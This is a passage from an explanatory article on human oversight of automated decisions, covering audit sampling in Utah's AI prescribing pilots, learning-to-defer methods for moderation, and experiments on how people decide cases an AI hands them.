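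Under a 10% audit, a bad prescription has a 90% chance of not being reviewed. The pilot therefore depends heavily on patients' reports. A company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, which pauses the AI's independent prescribing and returns every case to physicians. This works for harm that patients notice and report, but a person whose rash was never acne may stop using the cream without reporting the error.

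Utah also addresses who is responsible. Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, and the state's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm that its AI's outputs cause.

An earlier Utah pilot shows why strata matter. AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs, and physicians were to check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. That averages little more than one patient per drug, and common drugs would probably take up most of the checks. The state has since changed the agreement so that physicians approve the first 250 prescriptions in each group of medications in advance.

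In an April 2026 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The advocacy group Public Citizen objects to staged designs in general, saying that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" (*Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy*, 2026).

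Such a design is meant to have people review decisions only from time to time, so the objection is strongest where one mistake can do lasting harm before anyone samples it. The state office says it is less willing to test an AI where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. It has excluded controlled substances from every prescribing pilot so far, and it removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from Doctronic's list.

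## Can a system tell which cases to hand to people?

Checking a sample of automated decisions shows how often they are wrong, but only after the system has made them. Under deferral, the system tries to identify the cases it is likely to get wrong and hands them to people instead of deciding them itself.

### The classical rule

The standard rule for this comes from a 1970 paper by Chow. It compares the expected cost of a mistake with the cost of a review. If a mistake costs 1 and a review costs c, then:

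hand the case over if 1 − probability of the most likely answer > c

The left side is the chance that the model is wrong, provided its probabilities are accurate. If a wrong decision costs a site 50 cents and a review costs 10 cents, c is 0.2. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the two-class case with this value. In moderation, the system would remove a comment if the probability that it is toxic is above 0.8, keep it if the probability is below 0.2, and send everything in between to a person. It would remove the "absolute menace" joke, which scored 0.84, without review.

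The thresholds move when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) assigns a loss of 5 to leaving up a toxic comment, 1 to removing a harmless one and 0.5 to a review. If the probability of toxicity is p, keeping the comment has an expected loss of 5p and removing it 1 − p. Review has the lowest expected loss when p is between 0.1 and 0.5. The system should keep the comment when p is below that range and remove it when p is above.

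### Learning to defer

The classical rule applies the same penalty to every review, as if people were equally good at every case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced "learning to defer" to drop that assumption. In its example, a model is poor at detecting unpigmented melanoma. The classical rule would send those patients to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting it, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

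Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the loss of the whole system as:

L(h, r) = E[ ℓ(x, y, h(x)) × 1{r(x) = 0} + ℓ_exp(x, y, m) × 1{r(x) = 1} ]

- x is the case and y is the right answer.
- h(x) is the classifier's answer and m is the person's answer.
- r(x) is the output of the "rejector", the part that chooses who decides. It is 0 if the system decides and 1 if it hands the case over.
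- 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in the braces is true and 0 otherwise, so each case adds only the cost of whoever decided it.
- ℓ is the cost of the classifier's answer. In the simplest version, it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.
- ℓ_exp is the cost of handing the case over. It is 1 if the person is wrong and 0 if the person is right, plus an optional charge for the person's time.
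- E is the average over all cases and over the answers people give to them.

If ℓ_exp is the same number c for every case, this becomes the classical problem. Otherwise, the system minimizes the loss by handing over exactly the cases where the person's expected error, plus any penalty for time, is lower than the model's. The invented cases below use c = 0.2 for the classical rule and a time penalty of 0.02 for learning to defer.

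| Model's chance of being right | Person's chance of being right | Classical rule | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | Model decides | Person decides |
| 70% | 60% | Person decides | Model decides |
| 70% | 95% | Person decides | Person decides |

A computer cannot easily minimise this loss directly, so Mozannar and Sontag add "hand over" to the classifier's list of possible answers and train it with a substitute:

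training loss = −log(probability of the right label) − 1{person was right} × log(probability of "hand over")

Choosing the right label for a training example always lowers the loss, and handing the example over also lowers it if the person got that example right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising this substitute loss leads to the best possible rule, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. To use this method, developers need a record of what people decided on at least some of the training examples.

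Training both parts together lets a limited model focus on the cases people get wrong. In an image test with only 2,000 training examples, this method reached 70% accuracy, compared with 62% for a method that estimated the model's and the person's reliability separately. On 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, the two methods were nearly equal, at 92.9% and 92.4% with one of the simulated reviewers.

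The tweet test also showed that deferral can make a system less fair. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often harmless tweets in African-American English were flagged than other harmless tweets. The gap was 23 percentage points for the classifier alone and 3 points for a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on both groups, but 45 points when the separate-estimates method combined the two. A fair reviewer does not guarantee a fair system, so a site has to measure fairness for the classifier and reviewer together.

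### Confident errors under distribution shift

Both rules depend on estimates from past data. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), a theoretical paper, assumes a fixed deployment distribution, meaning that the mix of cases stays the same. The invented example below shows what can happen when that mix changes.

| | Familiar material | New material |
|---|---|---|
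| Cases per day | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Cases the system decides | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| Its average confidence on them | 95% | 95% |
| Its actual error rate on them | 5% | 25% |
| Its mistakes | 45,000 | 225,000 |
| Cases handed to people | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Mistakes grow fivefold, but the review queue does not grow. With c = 0.2, the classical rule lets the system decide because the estimated error chance is 5%, although the true chance of 25% calls for a review. A learned rule fails in the same way. If people are right 90% of the time, it still favors the system, whose estimated accuracy is 95%. On the new material, people would make 90,000 mistakes on these cases, compared with the system's 225,000.

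Managers who watch only the queue would miss the change, but a random audit of 860 automated decisions would reveal it by finding about 215 mistakes instead of 43. Confidence does not always stay this high on new material, but predictions with high scores can still often be wrong. Lai and colleagues' classifier had a precision of only 0.58 on Reddit at a threshold of 0.93.

If its confidence were accurate, the system would instead hand over all 900,000 cases, and the queue would be ten times as long.

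People's reliability can also change, for example when they get tired. Mou and Wynn (2026) point out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that most work on learning to defer treats this reliability as fixed. Their method uses the reviewer's recent record in deciding whether to hand over the next case, and it outperformed earlier methods on tasks that included detecting hate speech.

### Choosing cases when reviews are limited

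In 2021, Kivlichan and colleagues studied which comments a moderator should review when the number of reviews is fixed. They tested the Wikipedia-trained classifiers described earlier on Wikipedia and news comments. The moderator could review between 0.1% and 20% of the comments, and the model classified the rest.

They compared two ways to choose comments for review. One took the comments with the highest toxicity scores. The other took the most uncertain ones, measured as p × (1 − p), which is largest when the score p is 0.5. They also introduced "review efficiency", the share of reviewed comments that the model would have got wrong:

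accuracy after review = model's accuracy + share reviewed × review efficiency

If a model is 96% accurate, people review 2% of comments and 40% of those would have been mistakes, accuracy rises to 96.8%.

When moderators reviewed the comments the model was most uncertain about, the model and moderator together were better at separating toxic comments from harmless ones on both sites. Review efficiency rose by more than 30 percentage points. On Wikipedia, the choice of review strategy mattered more than the choice among five types of model.

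The efficiency advantage was less stable on the news comments. Once the moderator could review about 2% of them, choosing by toxicity score became more efficient for models trained in the standard way. Kivlichan and colleagues explain that the models produced more false positives than false negatives, so a long list of high-scoring comments contained many mistakes. This change occurred at a much smaller review share than on Wikipedia because toxic comments were rarer. A site that tests review strategies only on familiar comments could therefore choose a less efficient one.

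Uncertainty-based review is also poor at catching confident errors. If unfamiliar slang raises the toxicity score of the forum's joke to 0.97, its uncertainty is only 0.03, so it goes near the end of the review queue. Choosing by toxicity score would put the joke near the front, but neither strategy would find abuse that scores 0.02.

No people took part in the study. Its simulated moderator, which the paper calls an "oracle", was right about every comment. With a real moderator, the gain is smaller:

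gain in accuracy = share reviewed × (review efficiency − moderator's error rate)

If the moderator in the example above is wrong on 15% of the reviewed comments, accuracy rises to 96.5% instead of 96.8%. If review efficiency is only 10%, the same moderator lowers accuracy to 95.9%. Comments that are hard for a model may also be hard for people, so moderators' real error rates could be high on the comments this strategy selects.

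### Deferral with a queue

Reviewing a fixed share of posts ignores how long they wait for review. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models a platform where posts arrive continuously. The system immediately keeps or removes each post and decides whether to add it to the review queue. If a reviewer later finds the decision was wrong, the platform reverses it for the rest of the time people would view the post. In this model, the system has only a post's type to go on, while reviewers always recognise whether the post is harmful.

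Their model has three kinds of loss:

- Classification loss occurs when the system has too few reviewed examples of a type and makes the wrong default decision for it.
- Idiosyncrasy loss occurs when the default is right for the type on average but wrong for a particular post, and nobody reviews that post.
- Delay loss occurs while a wrong decision stands because the post is waiting for review.

Sending more posts to reviewers reduces idiosyncrasy loss but increases delay loss. Lykouris and Weng balance the two with this rule:

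add the post to the queue if weight × expected loss per period × number of periods in view ≥ posts of that type already waiting

Suppose the weight is 0.1 and posts stay in view for 100 periods. A post with an expected loss of 0.5 per period joins the queue if no more than five posts of its type are waiting. A post with an expected loss of 0.05 per period joins only if none are waiting. The expected loss required to join therefore rises as the queue grows, unlike a fixed confidence threshold.

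Lykouris and Weng compare each policy with an idealised benchmark with the same number of reviewers. If posts stay in view 100 times longer, the extra loss relative to the benchmark can grow 100-fold when people review everything or nothing. Under this rule, its upper limit grows only tenfold.

Reviewers' decisions also serve as the system's training data, so it learns only about reviewed posts. In one of the paper's examples, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful. Text posts stay in view 96 times longer than videos, and many are already waiting when the first videos arrive. The queue for text is always longer, so reviewers almost certainly never reach a video. Without any reviewed videos, the system has no evidence that they are harmful, so it keeps them all and can't correct the mistake.

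The paper's remedy is a separate queue that holds one post at a time, drawn from types whose default is still uncertain. Reviewers take that post first. This would get the videos reviewed, but it would not catch every confident error. The model assumes that the range of harm within each type never changes, so a type the system has already learned would not return to this queue if its meaning shifted. Random samples of automated decisions would still include posts of that type. Lykouris and Weng support their design with proofs and simulations but did not test it with human reviewers.

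### Predicting when a language model is wrong

Language models need some way to turn their answers into a usable confidence level. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, had nine models answer moderation questions with one digit, which stood for yes, no, not enough evidence, or not covered by the policy. They then trained a small "error predictor" that used the probabilities of the digits, the model's stated confidence and the two inconclusive answers to estimate whether each answer was right. The inconclusive answers also help decide where a case should go, because cases without enough evidence need a senior reviewer, while cases the policy doesn't cover show that the policy needs improving.

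On English texts, the error predictor was much better at choosing cases for review than a simple measure based on the gap in probability between the top two answers. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini, an older model, which got 150 of about 900 test answers wrong. The numbers of mistakes caught are inferred from the paper's accuracy scores. In the last column, each review counts as 0.64 of a mistake, the ratio Bachar and colleagues used.

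| Policy | Answers reviewed | Mistakes caught | Share of reviews that caught a mistake | Total cost, in mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every answer | 0 | 0 | – | 150 |
| Gap between top two answers | 331 | 117 | 35% | 245 |
| Error predictor | 148 | 105 | 71% | 140 |

Bachar and colleagues report that the error predictor cut costs by 71% compared with the simple measure. Their formula exaggerates the saving because it counts only missed mistakes as costs and then also subtracts the cost of the mistakes that reviewers caught. Counting each review and each missed mistake once gives a saving of 43% compared with the simple measure and only 7% compared with trusting every answer. The second saving is so small because, under the classical rule with c = 0.64, reviews lower the total cost only if more than 64% of them catch a mistake.

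On a harder set of videos in 12 languages, only 38 of the 80 reviews for GPT-4o mini caught a mistake, so at this price the site would have done better to trust every answer. Reviews might be worthwhile if mistakes cost more. For three of the nine models, the error predictor saved nothing on the videos compared with the best simple measure, even by the paper's own formula. Bachar and colleagues trained and tested the predictor on parts of the same dataset, so these results do not show how well it would work under distribution shift.

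### Mistakes and disagreements

Some comments are hard to moderate because reasonable people disagree about them. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) tested whether disagreement among AI agents could identify such comments. They created five agents by giving GPT-5.4 Nano different prompts, which emphasised harm, context, community norms, free expression and the law. Each agent chose to keep or remove a comment and wrote a justification. The system counted the agents as agreeing if at least four made the same choice, and measured how similar their justifications were.

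The test used 1,000 items from an existing hate-speech dataset that records each annotator's rating. Human disagreement is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Agents' justifications | Agents' decisions | Items | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Split | 127 | 0.81 |
| Different | Split | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar | Agree | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Agree | 197 | 0.34 |

People disagreed most when the agents gave similar reasons but reached different decisions. The combined method separated the most disputed quarter of items from the rest with a score of 0.72, where 0.5 is chance. The agents' votes alone scored 0.66, and a single agent's stated confidence scored 0.61. But the agents split on 76% of the items, so reviewing every split would be impractical. Wawer and Chudziak suggest automating cases where agents agree for similar reasons, but people disagreed more on those than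 on cases where agents agreed for different reasons. There were only 41 such items, so the difference may be partly chance.

A model can even be slightly more confident about cases on which people disagree. Yadav tested a cheap commercial classifier on 142,658 news comments, using existing records of the share of raters who had called each one toxic. The classifier's uncertainty scored 0.46 at identifying the most disputed quarter of comments, a little worse than chance. It was often confident about sarcastic or coded comments that divided the raters. In a sample of ordinary traffic, when it gave a comment a 0.97 probability of being toxic, on average only 49% of raters had called the comment toxic.

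Asking the classifier separately about six aspects of toxicity, such as threats and insults, worked much better, and the uncertainty across those answers scored 0.75. The improvement disappeared on hate-speech comments from another platform, where the score was 0.52. The method also didn't help specialised moderation models such as Perspective, whose confidence already followed human disagreement fairly well.

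The original confidence was nevertheless better at choosing reviews that reduced costs, while the six-question method did no better than random selection. Under Yadav's costs, keeping and removing a comment have equal expected costs when the probability of toxicity is about 0.17, so review is most useful near that point. The classifier overestimated toxicity, and its score of 0.5 corresponded to a true probability of about 0.24, so its most uncertain comments happened to be near the point where review was most useful. Recalibrating the scores or changing the costs could remove this advantage, so Yadav recommends calculating the expected cost directly if calibrated probabilities are available.

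A site therefore has to decide whether its reviewers should correct mistakes or settle disputes. If raters split evenly on a comment, sending it to one moderator adds only one more opinion, so a panel or a clearer policy would settle the dispute better.

### Who reviewed the cases in these tests?

| Work | Reviewer |
|---|---|
| Madras and colleagues | Simulated people, some of them biased or inconsistent |
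| Mozannar and Sontag | Simulated people; one image test drew answers from real crowdworkers' labels |
| Kivlichan and colleagues | A simulated moderator who was always right |
| Lykouris and Weng | Simulated reviewers who were always right |
| Bachar and colleagues | No live reviewer; the dataset's labels counted as the right answers |
| Wawer and Chudziak | No live reviewer; existing ratings measured human disagreement |
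| Yadav | No live reviewer; existing ratings measured human disagreement, and reviews had a fixed cost |

None of these tests had a person decide a case after the system handed it over. Wawer and Chudziak call for a study with human reviewers that would compare their method with confidence-based routing on decision quality, consistency, workload and review time.

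## How do people decide the cases an AI hands them?

Researchers usually evaluate deferral by recording a model's answer and a person's answer to every case separately, then replacing the model's answer with the person's wherever the system would have handed the case over. The person answered with no AI involved, so this method assumes that people decide a case the same way when a system hands it to them.

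A wrong assumption about people's accuracy can erase the benefit of deferral. In the earlier example, moderators who err on 15% of the comments they review raise a model's accuracy from 96% to 96.5%. If the handover itself raises their error rate to 25%, accuracy rises only to 96.3%. At 45%, accuracy falls to 95.9%, because the model alone would have got only 40% of those comments wrong. A system that learned from the old answers would also choose the wrong cases to hand over, because it compares the model's accuracy with an outdated estimate of the person's.

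### Wildlife photographs with four messages

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested whether the message that accompanies a deferred case affects people's accuracy. They used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. About seven in ten show no animal, because heat or wind often sets off the camera. Their system sorted images into "animal" and "no animal" and gave people the roughly 1% whose scores fell in an uncertain range. They estimated that this would cut the human work from 302 hours a month to at most three.

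The deferred images were harder for the model, which was right on only 57.7% of them, compared with 97.8% of the images it kept. The experiment used 80 deferred images, chosen so that the model was right on exactly half.

The 198 participants, recruited online, first practiced on ten images with the AI's help. Each person then judged all 80 images, 20 with each of four messages. Nobody told the participants that the system had deferred on every image.

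| What participants saw | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No message | – | 58.4% |
| Deferral only | "AI model deferred" | 61.9% |
| Prediction only | "AI model predicts no animal present" | About 56.5% |
| Both | "AI model deferred, but predicts no animal present" | About 59% |

The last two figures follow from averages in the paper. People did best when they knew that the system had deferred but did not see its prediction. They did 3.5 percentage points better than with no message, a statistically significant difference.

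Compared with no message, a wrong prediction lowered people's accuracy by 8.7 points, to 41.9%, while a right one raised it by only 5.1 points. Bondi and colleagues attribute the difference to people and the model finding the same images difficult. Without any message, people agreed with the model on 69.6% of the images it got right but only 44.9% of those it got wrong, so a wrong prediction could change more people's answers.

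The researchers think participants concentrated harder because the deferral message signalled that an image was difficult. They did not record response times, which might have supported this explanation. The extra effort seems to have helped mainly on images the model predicted correctly. When the model was wrong, participants' accuracy stayed close to 50%, the level expected from guessing, with every message except the prediction alone, which lowered accuracy below that level.

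This experiment shows that the message matters, but it does not fully test the assumption that people's behaviour stays unchanged. Participants saw the images without a message after practising with the AI, and mixed in with images that had messages, so no participant worked as if the AI did not exist. Bondi and colleagues also doubt that their specific results would hold for other data or users. Two experts on the Serengeti images did improve with the deferral message, but the four messages affected them somewhat differently.

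### Clinicians and withheld predictions

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) compared selective prediction with decisions clinicians made before they saw any AI output. In the study, 259 doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners in nine US states read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous breathing problem. It is often caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), alone or in combination. Each condition has its own standard treatment, so every patient required three separate decisions.

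Each clinician treated nine patients, the first three without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see an AI's score for all three conditions and 134 to selective prediction, in which the words "the model defers to you" replaced some of the scores. Three of the remaining six patients had at least one prediction that the researchers had marked as harmful.

The clinicians made every decision themselves, so this experiment covers only the human side of deferral. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) distinguishes between a system that determines who decides a case and one that determines only what the person sees.

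Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to choose which of the AI's 135 predictions to withhold. Only about a tenth of the 28 they withheld were correct, compared with 91% of the 107 they showed. A real system would not have the diagnoses, so it would show some wrong predictions and withhold more correct ones, and would probably do worse. The table covers only decisions about the 28 conditions. An asterisk marks a significant difference from working without AI.

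| | Without AI | All predictions shown | Selective prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50%* | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41%* | 42%* |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55%* | 41% |
| Diagnoses that were right | 63% | 53%* | 62% |
| Conditions that clinicians missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Conditions that clinicians wrongly diagnosed | 28% | 44%* | 21% |

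A simulation would have assumed that, when a prediction is withheld, clinicians make 62% of treatment decisions correctly and miss 31% of needed treatments. They actually made 55% correctly and missed 42%. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the drop in accuracy was not and may be due to chance. Withholding the wrong predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments.

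The evidence is weaker for diagnoses, which the researchers had named as their primary outcome before collecting data. Diagnostic accuracy recovered almost completely, and the rise in missed conditions from 39% to 46% was not statistically significant. The researchers emphasise treatments because those affect patients directly.

The order of the cases is another weakness. The cases without AI always came first, and the share of treatments missed rose by about ten points in both groups afterwards. Fatigue could explain part of that rise, and a third group working without AI throughout would have shown how much.

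On the 107 predictions that both groups saw, treatment accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 81% for clinicians who saw every prediction and 83% for those with selective prediction. Weighting the two sets of conditions by their size gives an overall accuracy of roughly 73% without AI, 75% with all predictions and 77% with selective prediction. Selective prediction therefore had the highest average accuracy, at least when selection was almost perfect. A hospital might still reject it, because failing to treat these patients may do more harm than treating them unnecessarily, as Jabbour and colleagues note.

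### Why would silence lead to missed treatments?

One explanation is that clinicians treat a missing score as a negative result. If the screen shows scores for heart failure and COPD but none for pneumonia, a clinician may conclude that the AI found no pneumonia. The researchers tried to prevent this by making clinicians select a statement that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" before continuing. But people can select the right statement and still forget it while assessing a difficult patient.

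Computer aids for reading mammograms draw a box around suspicious areas. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) describes earlier experiments in which people missed more cancers when the aid failed to mark them than when they had no aid.

With such an aid, a missing box is evidence that an image contains no mass. In Kunar and Watson's first experiment, 150 of the 200 images without a mass had no box, and neither did 40 of the 200 images with a mass. An image without a box therefore had a 21% chance of containing a mass (40 of 190), compared with 50% for all images. People were right to take a missing box as a sign that there was probably no mass, though they risked overlooking those 40. The clinicians had less reason to draw that conclusion, because they had read that a withheld score could accompany either answer.

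The other explanation is availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely when it comes to mind easily. A high score for heart failure that remains visible brings that diagnosis to mind, and the clinician may treat it without giving pneumonia enough thought.

The experiment cannot separate these two explanations, which suggest different remedies. If clinicians read the AI's silence about a condition as "no", a clearer message might help. If the visible scores distract them from that condition, they may need to judge it before seeing the scores.

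On a scale from 1 to 4, clinicians rated these patients as more difficult under selective prediction (1.27 on average) than without AI (1.17). If Bondi and colleagues are right that a sense of difficulty makes people concentrate, the effect was not enough to prevent the missed treatments here.

Experience with clinical decision-support tools may help. Missed treatments rose from 30% without AI to 43% under selective prediction among the 181 clinicians who had not used such tools, but only from 35% to 37% among the 78 who had. But the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and Jabbour and colleagues did not test these subgroup differences for significance.

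### One answer or several

The deferral message helped people find animals, but clinicians who saw one missed more treatments. The most likely reason is that the tasks differed in their number of outputs. In the wildlife task, the AI gave only one answer, so when it withheld that answer, nothing else on the screen distracted people, and they could easily take "deferred" to mean "this one is hard". The clinicians usually still saw scores for the patient's other conditions, so they had to reason from a partial set of answers. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that results from tasks with a single output do not carry over directly to tasks with several.

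Neither experiment varied the number of outputs, so this remains a hypothesis. The studies also measured different things. Bondi and colleagues compared messages within an AI-assisted task and reported overall accuracy on equal numbers of animal and empty images. If the deferral message had made people miss more animals but report fewer in empty images, overall accuracy might not have shown the change. Researchers could test the hypothesis by giving clinicians the same patients with either one condition to judge or all three.

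In some tasks, knowing about the handover may make little difference. According to the review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), Hemmer and colleagues found that people performed better and were more satisfied when an AI handed them cases, whether or not they knew it was doing so.

### How to word a deferral message

For a task with one answer, the wildlife experiment supports telling people that the system has deferred and leaving out its prediction, although showing the AI's assessment brought a small gain in a test described in the next section. When other scores stay on the screen, "the model defers to you" appears too vague. Although none of these experiments tested such wording, a message could name the remaining task, for example, "The system has not assessed pneumonia. Check for it yourself."

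The timing of the information may matter as much as the wording. Kunar and Watson cite an experiment in which people missed fewer cancers when they examined the mammogram before seeing the computer's marks than when they saw both together. A medical system could similarly prompt the user to judge the withheld condition before it shows its scores for the others.

Warnings have mixed results. In Kunar and Watson's experiments, people without medical training searched mammograms for masses with an aid that marked the images. A mild warning that the aid could cause them to miss a cancer had no effect. When half of the images contained a mass, a stronger warning with explicit instructions reduced both misses and false alarms caused by wrong marks. When only 10% contained a mass, the stronger warning reduced false alarms but not misses.

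The message to moderators must also be true. On the gaming forum, it would be wrong to tell them that a handover is unrelated to whether a comment is abusive, because the forum publishes everything that scores below 0.30 without review. Suppose 3% of all comments are abusive and the system hands over 10% of comments, including 45% of the abusive ones. Then 13.5% of the queue is abusive, more than four times the rate on the whole site. The forum could audit the queue to find the actual rate and tell moderators what it is.

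Withholding advice on some decisions can also change how people treat the AI's later advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) analysed 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions. One group received advice every time. The other group read that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, then saw "No advice available." on two randomly chosen decisions. Both groups received the same kind of advice on the last two decisions.

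Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest, 53% of the selective group accepted the later advice, compared with 38% of those who had received advice every time. Among the others, 68% of the selective group and 73% of those who had always received advice accepted it, which was not a significant difference. Moderators who are confident in their own judgement might likewise pay more attention to a system that sometimes gives no advice. This would help only when the system's advice is right. The advice in the experiment was always right, so Wolczynski and colleagues could not test whether withholding advice in some cases also makes people follow bad advice.

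### What would carry over to a moderation queue?

A moderator who only chooses "keep" or "remove" faces one question, as in the wildlife task, but many moderation models score several categories. Suppose the Polish post about curtains reached a moderator with low scores for harassment and violence and a blank for self-harm. The moderator, in much the same position as the clinicians, might overlook the category that mattered. A site could avoid this by hiding all the scores on handed-over comments or by requiring a decision on each blank category.

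The benefit of the deferral message is less certain to carry over to comment moderation. In the wildlife experiment, half of the images had the message, which distinguished them from the rest. In a queue where the system has handed over every comment, they all have the message, so moderators can't use it to decide where to concentrate. Participants also judged only 80 images, while moderators work through hundreds of comments a day.

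Both experiments also had a far higher proportion of positive cases than many moderation queues. Two other studies suggest that an imbalance between positive and negative cases itself causes mistakes, though in opposite directions.

In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) told 226 participants that a model had handed them 150 images of galaxies to classify as smooth or non-smooth. Participants correctly classified 79% of the smooth galaxies when these made up 10% of the images, 72% when they made up half, and 62% when they made up 90%. Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies also fell as they became more common. The researchers did not tell participants the proportions or whether their answers were right. They suggest that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers.

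Other research finds that people miss rare things, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When the students knew that only 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, they missed 51.1% of those cells. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because a vote amplifies a mistake that most people make. Epping and colleagues list content policy violations among the rare events that such errors affect, although no AI had handed the students the images in this experiment.

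The students leaned towards the common answer, while the galaxy participants seem to have leaned towards the rare one, perhaps because only the students knew the proportions. If so, new moderators might at first remove too many harmless comments, then begin to miss abuse as they learned that most of the queue was harmless. Telling them the true rate could make them start missing abuse sooner. With 100 abusive comments in a queue of 1,000, a miss rate like the students' would leave 51 of them up.

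Deferral changes the mix of cases people review. When Pesenti and colleagues made one class of tweets rare in the training data, that class's share of the deferred tweets rose from about half to about 90% with all three deferral methods they tested. A model trained on few examples of abuse might therefore hand people a queue that is mostly abusive.

Tiredness can lead moderators to remove more harmless comments. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick cite a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 83% of healthy scans in the early morning but only 72% in the late morning. The same drop among moderators would add about 100 wrongful removals for every 900 harmless comments in the queue.

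Epping and colleagues also tested remedies on a platform where people label medical images and receive feedback on some of them. Only 20% of the unlabelled images showed a cancerous cell. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback images showed one, and also when they could give a probability instead of a yes or no. A site could similarly add comments with known answers to the moderators' queue, make half of those comments abusive, and show moderators how they did on them. This would take reviewing time, and the extra abusive comments could lead moderators to remove too much.

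None of these experiments compared familiar cases with out-of-distribution ones, so a site has to test its own queue with its own moderators, counting missed abuse and wrongful removals separately. The site would need about 300 abusive comments per version of the message to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed abuse from 31% to 42%, which is as large as the clinicians' rise. If 10% of the queue is abusive, that means reviewing 3,000 comments per version, which takes 25 hours at 30 seconds each.

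## Which design does best when they are tested against each other?

Most experiments tested one design at a time, on different tasks and with different people, so their results do not rank the designs. A ranking requires the same cases, the same model and similar people under each design. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) made such a comparison in fact-checking. The researchers measured how people respond to an AI's probabilities, used the measurements to predict which design would do best, and tested the predictions on new participants. An August 2026 revision adds a projection to a newer model.

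### V(x) and the rule for automation

Participants judged whether a statement was true or false, and the AI gave a probability x that it was true. The central quantity is V(x), the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing x. The AI's probability x has to be calibrated.

If the machine decides, it picks the likelier answer. It calls a statement with x = 0.81 true and is right 81% of the time, and it calls one with x = 0.24 false and is right 76% of the time. Its accuracy is therefore max(x, 1 − x), the larger of the two numbers. To get the most right answers, the system should compare this with what a person would achieve:

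automate if max(x, 1 − x) > V(x); otherwise give the case to a person

The table applies the rule to estimates from the experiment's first stage.

| AI's probability (x) | Machine right | Person right, V(x) | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% | Machine |
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% | Person |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 0.65 | 65% | 67% | Person |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% | Machine |

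At 0.5 the AI can only guess and scores 50%, while people score 62% because they can look the statement up. At 0.81 people score 79%, less than the 81% they would have scored by copying the AI.

A perfectly rational person would never score below the machine, because they could always copy it and would depart from it only for a good reason, so automation would never increase accuracy. Whether automation improves accuracy therefore depends on the mistakes people make when they use the AI, as well as on how good the AI is. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different model. In that model, automation is never best if people combine the evidence ideally, but it becomes best above some level of AI capability if they count shared evidence twice.

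Learning to defer usually compares the machine with a person's past decisions. V(x) instead measures accuracy after the person has seen the AI's probability, so it includes the effects of any over-reliance, overconfidence or loss of effort.

Agarwal and colleagues predict the results of untested designs by assuming that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. Someone who sees 0.57 as the average for a group of statements should do as well as someone who sees 0.57 for a single statement. This assumption can fail if the statements for which the AI has high confidence are also easier for people, or if the person and the AI rely on the same evidence.

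### Measuring V(x)

The statements came from FEVEROUS, a database of claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia text and tables and that other annotators checked. Removing unsuitable ones left 41,969 statements, of which 65.4% were true. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers turned its raw scores into calibrated probabilities by sorting the scores into 200 bins and replacing each score with the share of true statements in its bin. GPT-4o was right on 73.3% of statements, only eight points better than calling every statement true.

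In the first stage, 1,501 people in the US each judged 30 statements and saw the AI's probability every time. They could use outside sources, and the screen linked to a Google search. They earned 35 cents for each right answer and had a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy. After each statement they learned the correct answer, which moderators rarely do.

On average, people got 73.5% right, almost the same as the AI alone, but the results differed greatly between cases. People did better than the AI when the probability it gave was between about 0.33 and 0.69, and worse outside that range.

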